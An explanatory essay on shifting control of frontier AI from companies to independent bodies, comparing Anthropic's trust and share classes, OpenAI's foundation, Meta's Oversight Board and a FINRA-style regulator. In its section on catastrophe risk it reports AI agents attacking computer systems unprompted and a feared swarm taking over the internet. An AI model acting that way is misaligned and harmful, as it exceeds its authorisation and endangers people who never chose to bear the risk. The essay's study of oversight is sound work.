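# Moving control of AI from companies to independent institutions: the routes, the resistance, and who would steer

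## What does it mean to hand over control of AI, and who holds it now?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their executives decide when a model is safe enough to sell, what it will refuse to do and who may use it. Legislators, academics and campaigners have long proposed moving some of those decisions elsewhere, and by 2026 several of the companies had published their own plans for doing so. A handover is a lasting transfer of decisions about AI from a company or government to another institution. People disagree about which decisions should move and to whom, and some think none should.

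### The powers that make up control

"Control of AI" covers at least six powers, which need not sit in the same hands.

Control of AI includes deciding whether and when to train a system, and when to release it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announcing that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. No outside body had ordered the delay. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg concedes that the heads of all frontier labs "currently have extensive authority over model releases".

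A developer also sets its model's rules of behaviour. Zuckerberg complains that a rival's model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the ground that standardised testing was unethical. Developers decide who can use their models, too. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model only to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) calls this decision possibly responsible but wholly unilateral.

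Whoever holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can run the model if they have enough computing power, much of which belongs to cloud companies. Moving the computing does not by itself change who sets the rules. Stanger points out that an AI agent on a person's own laptop still works under permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise.

The last power is to take the profits. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes rival offers to share them. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, Elon Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a 5% stake for the US government. These offers concern economic rights, meaning claims on profits or share value. A 5% holder can benefit from these without having control rights, such as the power to elect directors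 or block a release.

Ownership, regulation and governance can each change without the others. Altman's proposal would change who owns part of OpenAI but leave its managers in place. Regulation changed alone in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). No shares changed hands, and one of the models was back online early in July, so this was an intervention rather than a handover. Meta is changing its governance, meaning who decides inside the company and by what procedure. It is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them, though its founder still controls the company.

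### Five tests of independence

An independent institution is a body whose members, money and powers the parties it oversees cannot withdraw at will. Plenty of bodies have "independent" in their name and fall short of that. Five questions sort them out:

1. Who appoints and dismisses its members? It passes if the overseen party can do neither.
2. Who pays for it? It passes if the money arrives whatever the body finds.
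3. What may it inspect? It passes if it can see models, records and staff without asking the company's leave each time.
4. What may it order or forbid? It passes if its decisions bind. Advice fails.
5. Who can abolish it? It passes if the overseen party cannot close it or rewrite its remit alone.

Suppose a developer sets up a release board of five outside scientists who choose their own successors and whom the company cannot dismiss. They may read every internal safety test. The board passes the tests of appointment and inspection but fails three others: the company renews its budget each year, treats its conclusions as recommendations, and can dissolve it by a vote of the directors. If the scientists find a dangerous flaw and advise a delay, the company can release the model anyway and cut the board's budget at the next renewal, so their secure appointments and access to safety tests lose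 most of their value.

For example, Facebook created its Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on content decisions, but kept the power to decide what the board could review. The board was well funded, eventually with more than $200 million behind it. Yet in January 2025, Stanger recounts, Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board.

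A public body needs to be tested twice, once for independence from the companies and once for independence from the government of the day. A federal agency might pass all five tests of independence from Anthropic but fail the first when tested for independence from a president who can dismiss its head.

### Who decides in December 2026

The companies that develop AI mostly control it now. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), writes that today "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks." Executives make the decisions and boards of directors supervise them. Anthropic adds a trust to this structure, and OpenAI adds a non-profit foundation.

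The US government prefers voluntary rules. An executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency selects these models through a classified process. In September six companies signed the White House Accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that on December 3 a presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met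 executives from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia to set safety deadlines under the accord.

But Washington has more power than the word "voluntary" suggests. Weeks after Anthropic's models were withdrawn, officials pressed OpenAI to hold back a public launch, and the government published no standard for either case. The task force later told companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, adds that President Trump had threatened developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down, and that he put the head of the Federal Trade Commission on the task force while that agency was investigating several of the signatories. In effect, the executive branch has a veto that it uses occasionally, case by case and mostly in private.

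The European Commission, the EU's executive, has firmer legal authority. Under the AI Act, it can demand information about general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. But companies don't need its permission to train a model.

### How five companies say they want to be governed

The five largest American developers with published positions all accept some outside role. They differ most over whether anyone else should be able to stop a release. The table draws on the companies' own papers and on the comparison in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

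| Company | Main overseer | Could it stop a release? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal agency | Yes, within legal limits | Independent evaluators who publish their reviews |
| OpenAI | An existing federal testing centre, strengthened | Left open | Independent audits and incident reports |
| Google | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | No; developers certify themselves | Annual audits, with confidential reports |
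| Microsoft | A new licensing agency (2023 plan) | Yes, by refusing a licence | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | Its own board, with early government access | No | No external audits mentioned |

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is the most detailed on independence. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, and an agency could assign them at random in high-stakes cases so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Amodei has since gone further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November, including evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement,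 in which AI builds better AI.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. Its results on the five tests are mixed. Industry would pay for it and hold some of the board seats, auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, and a company could address the findings before the auditor finalised a report. But a government agency would supervise FARO and hold an ultimate veto over it.

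OpenAI wants mandatory national rules. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), it also calls for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main federal safety institution. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy agenda does not specify whether the centre should be able to halt a release.

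Microsoft's position is less clear. Its 2023 plan called for licences. In February 2026 its president, Brad Smith, said companies do not need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). By July he was telling Nolan that the US had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that the government lacked the tools it needs. Meta rejects pre-release review and would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff, so that officials could repair critical systems before the public gets access to the models.

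### The case for moving control

Altman recently said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade, and cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that people affected by a decision should have a part in making it. They rank arrangements on a ladder that rises from consumers with no say, through company-led consultation and government control, to control by citizens. None of the five company plans ranks above the third rung.

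Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that elected governments are free to legislate and that declining to do so is also a political choice. That argument has some force, as does the point that a poll in favour of safety standards is not a vote for any particular institution. But the US arrangements of 2026 came from private meetings and executive orders, not from a legislature that considered the question and decided against acting.

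The next argument for moving control away from companies is that they have a conflict of interest, because a developer earns money by releasing models and also judges whether they are safe to release. Amodei himself warns of a commercial race to the bottom in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The conflict extends to the companies' policy proposals. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Anthropic's plan also serves its wish to impress investors and consolidate its lead, and a critic in Tech Policy Press argues that Google's plan helps determine which harms count as AI problems. The companies can point to real restraint, since a six-week delay is costly when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can end a self-imposed delay whenever it chooses, and its competitors don't have to delay too.

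The most serious argument for moving control away from companies is the risk of catastrophe. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. Most victims would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company responsible, so no contract or share vote would protect them. Sceptics reply that knowing a danger is large does not settle who would manage it best. Zuckerberg adds that biological and chemical risks have few precedents to judge by, and that policy should adjust if harmful examples appear. Waiting for examples works when harms start small, but it is a poor plan when the first example could be the disaster.

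### The case for leaving it with the companies

The first issue is competence, because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Anthropic, which wants outside evaluation, admits that a mature independent evaluation industry does not yet exist. But independent institutions could acquire this expertise. Google's proposed body would pay market salaries, and evaluators embedded in the companies would learn from inside. How much risk the public should bear is also not a question that technical skill can settle.

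Speed is a related worry. Google argues that frontier AI moves too fast for traditional bureaucracy, and Zuckerberg argues that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. In an earlier policy essay, Amodei worried that early government measures were at least a year out of step with the technology. In June 2026, however, officials did get the models withdrawn once they believed they faced an urgent cyber risk. Smith thinks their difficulty was that export control was the only tool they had. Advocates of pacing would also slow development until oversight catches up.

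Meta mainly argues that competition checks power better than any overseer could. Zuckerberg imagines a court in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person wins even when in the wrong, but if everyone has such a lawyer, justice improves. The analogy suits contests between roughly matched opponents but applies poorly to a pathogen, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg has recast safety as a question of who holds AI, when it is also unclear whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg also concedes in his essay that a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's computing power could eventually outweigh everyone else combined, which weakens his argument. Competition would then protect people only if several labs built such systems at about the same time, or if companies kept most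 computing power working for individuals.

The hardest objection to answer is that the next controller may be worse than the companies. Zuckerberg warns of government tyranny, and the concern is reasonable even if his commercial interests are set aside. A transfer to the US executive branch in late 2026 would put AI under officials who had threatened companies for slowing down. Stanger, a critic of corporate control, likens Washington's secret review process to China's. Anthropic's framework contains a partial remedy. The agency might have to seek penalties in court, could act only on listed violations and not on its own estimate of risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits make abuse harder, but they also make the regulator slower and weaker. The objection is a reason not to hand control to whoever holds office, but it doesn't rule out a body, if one can be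 built, that passes the five tests against both companies and government.

### Five routes

A company can bind itself by giving an independent trust or board power over its directors or its releases. Developers can jointly found an industry body that sets and enforces rules for all of them. A legislature can give a public agency the power to inspect models and block dangerous ones. A state or public fund can own AI developers, or build its own AI systems and the computing power behind them. Governments can transfer some of their authority to an international institution that no single country directs.

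## Can a company place itself under independent control?

A company can place itself under independent control, up to a point, through its charter, the founding document it files with the state where it registers. The charter creates the company's shares and sets the rights attached to them. An ordinary share carries both a claim on profits and a vote for the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. But a company can separate these rights by issuing one share that earns nothing but carries the right to elect most of the board, then giving that share to people with no stake in the business.

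This binds a company more firmly than a promise, because managers cannot change a charter alone. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, both the board and the shareholders must approve an amendment, and holders of a class of shares generally vote separately on any change that would weaken their rights. Outsiders who hold a special share can therefore refuse to give it up, unless the company's documents provide a way to override them.

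Anthropic has taken this method further than its rivals. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market debut in November, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty does little for the public directly, since under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. It helps the directors more, because it shields a board that puts safety ahead of share value from investor lawsuits, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The legal form therefore allows the board to put safety first but doesn't require it to, so a great deal depends on who picks the directors.

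### Anthropic's five classes of share

The prospectus sets out five classes. Two of them, F and T, consist of a single share each.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
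| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The new Class F share guarantees the founders a majority of the general vote, which they did not have before the flotation, and that majority does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven together. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but a founder can give away as much as 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven went that far, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic between them and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

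The founders choose by majority how to cast the vote, so any four of them can decide it, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

### Counting the votes

An investor who bought every Class A share, for well over a trillion dollars, could not elect a single director alone. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and general votes fill the other three. The investor would cast 49.9% of those votes and the founders 50.1%, so the founders would fill all three seats. This calculation assumes that the founders sell their own Class A shares but keep control of the Class F vote. In practice, a founder who sells too many shares loses the right to help direct that vote.

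The one exception is that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. If Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favor of a candidate, for example, the founders' 50.1% splits the same way, and the candidate wins by that margin. Even during such a deadlock, the investor who owned all of Class A would fill only three seats, a minority of the board.

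The Class F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the trigger as two or fewer co-founders "or their successors". If founders can pass on their places, the share could outlast their careers.

Even then, ordinary shareholders would gain power slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, also from Reuters, reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once used to fend off hostile takeovers. The trust's share does not expire.

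Anthropic has therefore protected its directors fairly thoroughly from being thrown out by shareholders for turning down revenue. But the founders run the company and now control the general vote too, so the trust is the only body in the structure that might overrule them.

### What the trust can and cannot do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that its trustees manage the trust to achieve a purpose, whereas the trustees of most trusts serve named beneficiaries. The trust began with the right to elect one of five directors, and the charter raised that number in stages to a majority.

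Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, four of which were filled as of late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement was designed to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company's success.

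The founders helped pick the original trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, which keeps the company out of later appointments but lets a like-minded group keep appointing people who share its views. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

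The trust's main power is to elect and remove four directors. It may also advise the company, and it gets advance notice of certain major actions. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, had described the trust as able to block important decisions. It seems able to do so only indirectly, by electing directors who will block a decision or by replacing those who won't.

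The trust also lacks full control over one of the four seats, held by a "designated" director. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees, 凤凰网 reports. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require the committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts companies under a single controlling holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

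The four-to-three majority therefore slightly overstates the trust's control. The trust can fill three seats as it likes, and the founders can fill three. The trust may need the staff's support to fill the seventh.

The trust also left one of its board seats empty for months, although the rules allowed it to fill the seat. Jay Kreps, a director it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the company before its flotation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The vacancy left six directors, so votes could tie, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. He therefore needed only two other directors to win a contested vote, unless he had a conflict of interest.

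### Who could end the trust

According to loops, the charter allows the trust's special share to become an ordinary share, but only with the trust's own consent and large majorities of several other share classes. The trust can therefore block this route.

The trust's own agreement may also give stockholders a way around it. AI Lab Watch argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still secret, so outsiders could not check what majority the stockholders would need. A voting agreement that may bind the trust in its choice of directors was also secret.

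Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure described in the prospectus needs substantial agreement from several parties. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole filing, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The two accounts are compatible, because overruling the trust may require a great many people to agree, all of whom may work for Anthropic.

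In June, before the flotation, the headline of Gioino (2026) described the danger as coming from investors: *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Now, under Class F, outside investors cannot form even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders. Whatever power over the trust the investors lost has gone to the founders, whose decisions the trust exists to check.

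Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else comes to hold the trust's share. KSL reports that directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Shareholders would again be the only ones who could sue if the directors didn't.

### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in 2027 that would bring in billions of dollars. Its testers find that the model sometimes helps intruders break into hospital networks. Some testers believe new filters have solved the problem, and others want three more months. The chief executive sides with the testers who trust the filters.

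Executives and staff decide on the release in the ordinary course of business, while the board supervises. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, is more favourable, arguing that the filing does show who can pause a release, but tells investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Both may be right, because someone can have the power to pause a release even if, as in this example, nobody who wants it has to put it to a vote.

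Anthropic would face real financial pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) anticipates years in which the company asks investors for patience while it spends billions.

Suppose a worried director does bring the matter to the board. In October, both members of its safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were directors elected by the trust. If all four of the trust's directors vote to delay the release, they win four to three, but if the optimists persuade one of them, the release goes ahead by the same margin.

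The trustees could then replace the dissenting director, and they could do so on their own authority for three of the seats. If the dissenter holds the designated seat, the nominating committee could refer the question to the employees. Many employees care about safety and might back the trust, but many also stand to gain from the company's growth, and most will know the founders far better than they know the trustees.

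The trustees might not hear about the dispute in time. As examples of events requiring advance notice, loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares, and an ordinary product launch is neither. Outside assessors working inside the company might raise the alarm, but they have no vote. A company can also release a model in an afternoon, well before anyone could choose a new director, which takes weeks at least.

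The trust is much better placed in a slow disagreement. Over a year or two, it could fill four board seats with cautious people. These directors could require their approval for dangerous releases and dismiss a chief executive who ignored the rule. The founders' 50.1% would not help them keep those seats, so they would have to win over the employees and attack the trust itself.

### OpenAI's board uses its power

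In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. Instead, the directors of its non-profit chose their fellow directors and, from 2019, controlled a profit-making subsidiary. In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg it was important that the board could fire him.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and already supplied OpenAI's computing. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

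The board had all the legal power it needed, but it could not make the staff stay, and without them it controlled very little. The five tests of independence don't cover this problem because they concern formal powers. An overseer also needs the people and computers to keep the company running after it uses those powers, or it must be willing to let the company fail. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they acted against the seven founders, who have worked together since before the company existed.

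The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, as Stokel-Walker notes. The directors also explained their decision poorly. A board that could show the company's engineers a specific hazard might have kept the support of many more of them.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

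In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares, but a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that it can appoint and remove every director. Anthropic's trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors.

The memorandum also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, including halting the release of a model that would otherwise meet the company's own thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group would assess the hypothetical hospital model's risks and recommend safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, would decide whether the model was safe enough, and the committee could then block its release. OpenAI's published arrangements for releases are more definite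 than Anthropic's.

OpenAI also made these commitments to a public official, which makes them harder to drop quietly than promises a company makes only to itself. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law at UCLA and Loyola, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants.

Aprill is worried because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee, and "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." A director who votes on the company's board to sell a product aggressively may then have to decide, on the foundation's board, whether to stop it. OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's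 board as a non-voting observer.

Despite the two exceptions, the boards overlap too much for the foundation's to count as separate, and the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI also weakens its independence. The stake gives the foundation money that no executive can cut off, but it also makes the foundation richer when OpenAI's shares rise, so halting a profitable model would cost both the foundation and the company money. Anthropic's design is better here because its trustees have no financial interest in the outcome.

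### DeepMind asks too late

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. As part of the sale, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never published its membership. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had sought the kind of legal structure that non-profits use, because they believed no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Google refused, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff that the talks were over. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group.

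Google owned the shares and paid the bills, and the founders had lost their leverage when they sold their company. A company that intends to give up control has to do so before someone else has a reason to refuse. Anthropic created its trust while its founders could still set terms for new investors, who knew when they bought in what they would not control.

### Meta's board for single decisions

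Meta tried something narrower with its Oversight Board, which has no say in who runs the company. Meta put the board's initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust so that it could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped select the other members, and the rules do not allow members to be dismissed for how they decide cases.

The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its recommendations on general policy are advisory, though Meta must respond to them publicly. In its best-known case, the board constrained a decision of world importance, Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021. Facebook referred the decision to the board, which upheld the suspension in May but objected that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. The board gave Facebook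 six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook settled on two years.

The board also reported in its decision that Facebook had declined to answer seven of its 46 questions. Later that year the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The board had learned much of what it knew about the programme from a newspaper.

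So the board could correct Meta case by case, using facts that Meta supplied. When Zuckerberg rewrote the general rules in January 2025, the board's binding powers did not apply. An AI version of this design could work for disputes over individual users, such as when a developer cuts off someone's access. It would work poorly for releases, because the general decision is what matters there and an appeal cannot reverse the harm.

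### Whether structure changes conduct

Anthropic has passed up some profitable opportunities. It told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing for research and safety, and it restricted access to a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. But its founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, had their own ideas about safety well before the trust had a majority, and they might have made the same choices without the trust. Learning whether the structure matters would require a case in which the executives wanted to go ahead and the trust or its directors stopped them. No such case is publicly known, but companies would rarely announce one, so this is not strong evidence that the structure is weak. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to disclose very much.

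Freedom from investors is not enough by itself. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. For years the company pushed back against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. In that case, outside investors asked for more caution than the founder wanted. Class F would protect Anthropic's founders equally well whether or not they are wiser than Zuckerberg.

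Mowshowitz has a related doubt about the trustees. He writes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker and a global health executive know a lot about running institutions under pressure, but they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

The best defence of these designs is a comparison with an ordinary company, where investors elect every director and one who gives up billions for the public's benefit can expect to lose the seat. Anthropic's investors cannot vote out a majority of its board. The company has also warned them in writing that it may act against their financial interests in the short, medium or long term, so they have little ground for complaint if it does. These arrangements took effect without any action by Congress. A new federal agency may not exist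 by 2027, but if a crisis comes that year, Anthropic will already have directors who can see its internal evidence and dismiss its chief executive.

Defenders can also argue that the trust's power to appoint directors may work mostly through deterrence, which outsiders would never see. An executive who knows that four directors answer to someone else will drop some plans before proposing them. OpenAI's experience in 2023 doesn't refute this, since Altman's dismissal shook the company so badly that any later chief executive has reason to avoid a repeat. But directors may equally have learned from it to leave the chief executive alone.

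Insulation from shareholders doesn't seem to have cost investors much at other companies either. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Lichtenberg cites these figures in discussing Anthropic. They weaken the claim that investors will always penalize founder control, but they don't show that it causes success, because founders of the companies investors want most can demand the most control.

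I would be a mistake to dismiss all this as decoration.

### The five tests applied

| Test | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Mostly passes: trustees pick successors, but founders helped pick the first | Doubtful: many directors also sit on the company's board | Mostly passes: Meta chose the first co-chairs but cannot punish rulings |
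| Who pays? | Unclear: trustees have no stake, but the trust agreement was secret in October | Mixed: it has its own wealth, which rises with OpenAI's value | Mixed: Meta cannot take money back but decides whether to add more |
| What may it inspect? | Weak: advance notice of some actions | Better: shared directors see the company's business | Fails: Meta can decline to answer |
| What may it order? | Partly passes: it picks four directors but cannot set strategy | Passes: it can remove all directors, and its committee can halt a release | Partly passes: rulings on posts bind, policy advice does not |
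| Who can abolish it? | Partly passes: investors cannot, but founders and employees may be able to overrule it | Mostly passes: undoing it would break an agreement with a state | Fails: Meta controls its remit and future funding |

None of the three passes every test, and they fail different ones. OpenAI's foundation has the strongest formal powers, but the people who hold them are too close to the company. Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial ties to the company but weaker powers. Gioino reports that Fried, a Harvard law scholar, thinks OpenAI's foundation directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023, so how well even strong formal powers are used depends a lot on the character of whoever holds them.

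Several of the defects look easy to fix. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement, give the trustees a standing right to see safety tests, and require the board's approval for any release that its own testers dispute. OpenAI could fill the foundation's board with people who don't also sit on the company's board. None of these changes needs a new law, so if a developer declined to make them, the public would have reason to doubt how much independence it wanted.

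A company's charter can bind only that company. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, but a month later it announced a delay in training its next model. Even a trust that passed all five tests would have no authority over another developer, which could release a model with the same dangerous ability a few months later.

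## Can the AI industry create its own independent overseer?

Rival developers might accept limits that none would accept alone if one overseer had authority over all of them. Some industries have created such an overseer by funding a self-regulatory organisation, a body that sets and enforces rules for its members. Most of the 2026 plans for a similar body in AI copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

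### How FINRA governs brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit funded mainly by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, monitors each day's trading for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and more than 3,000 belong.

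FINRA's examiners visit each firm every few years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and sworn testimony, and FINRA can bar people from the industry for refusing. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm. In 2021 it fined the share-trading app Robinhood $57 million, FINRA's largest fine up to then, and ordered the company to pay about $13 million to customers harmed by outages and misleading information.

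The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules before they take effect. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A broker who loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Brokerages pay FINRA's fines because a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading for the public. If membership were optional, they might ignore the fines. FINRA also has a reason to write serious rules, because the SEC can change them and FINRA's members would rather draft the rules themselves than have the agency do it.

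The industry could not drop the public agency from this design. Thomas explains that under American constitutional law, a private body's rules cannot take effect without government approval. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, but it can still make mistakes. Bernard Madoff held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor, whose examiners inspected his brokerage for years without finding his Ponzi scheme, the largest on record. The SEC, a government agency, also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings, so the case is weak evidence against self-regulation in particular.

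### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year. The body would test for dangerous capabilities and for ways around a model's safeguards. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that the plan covered foreign and American models, both open and closed. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests revealed a major risk.

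Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. This seemed likely enough to happen that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy titled their Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the public-private version stalled.

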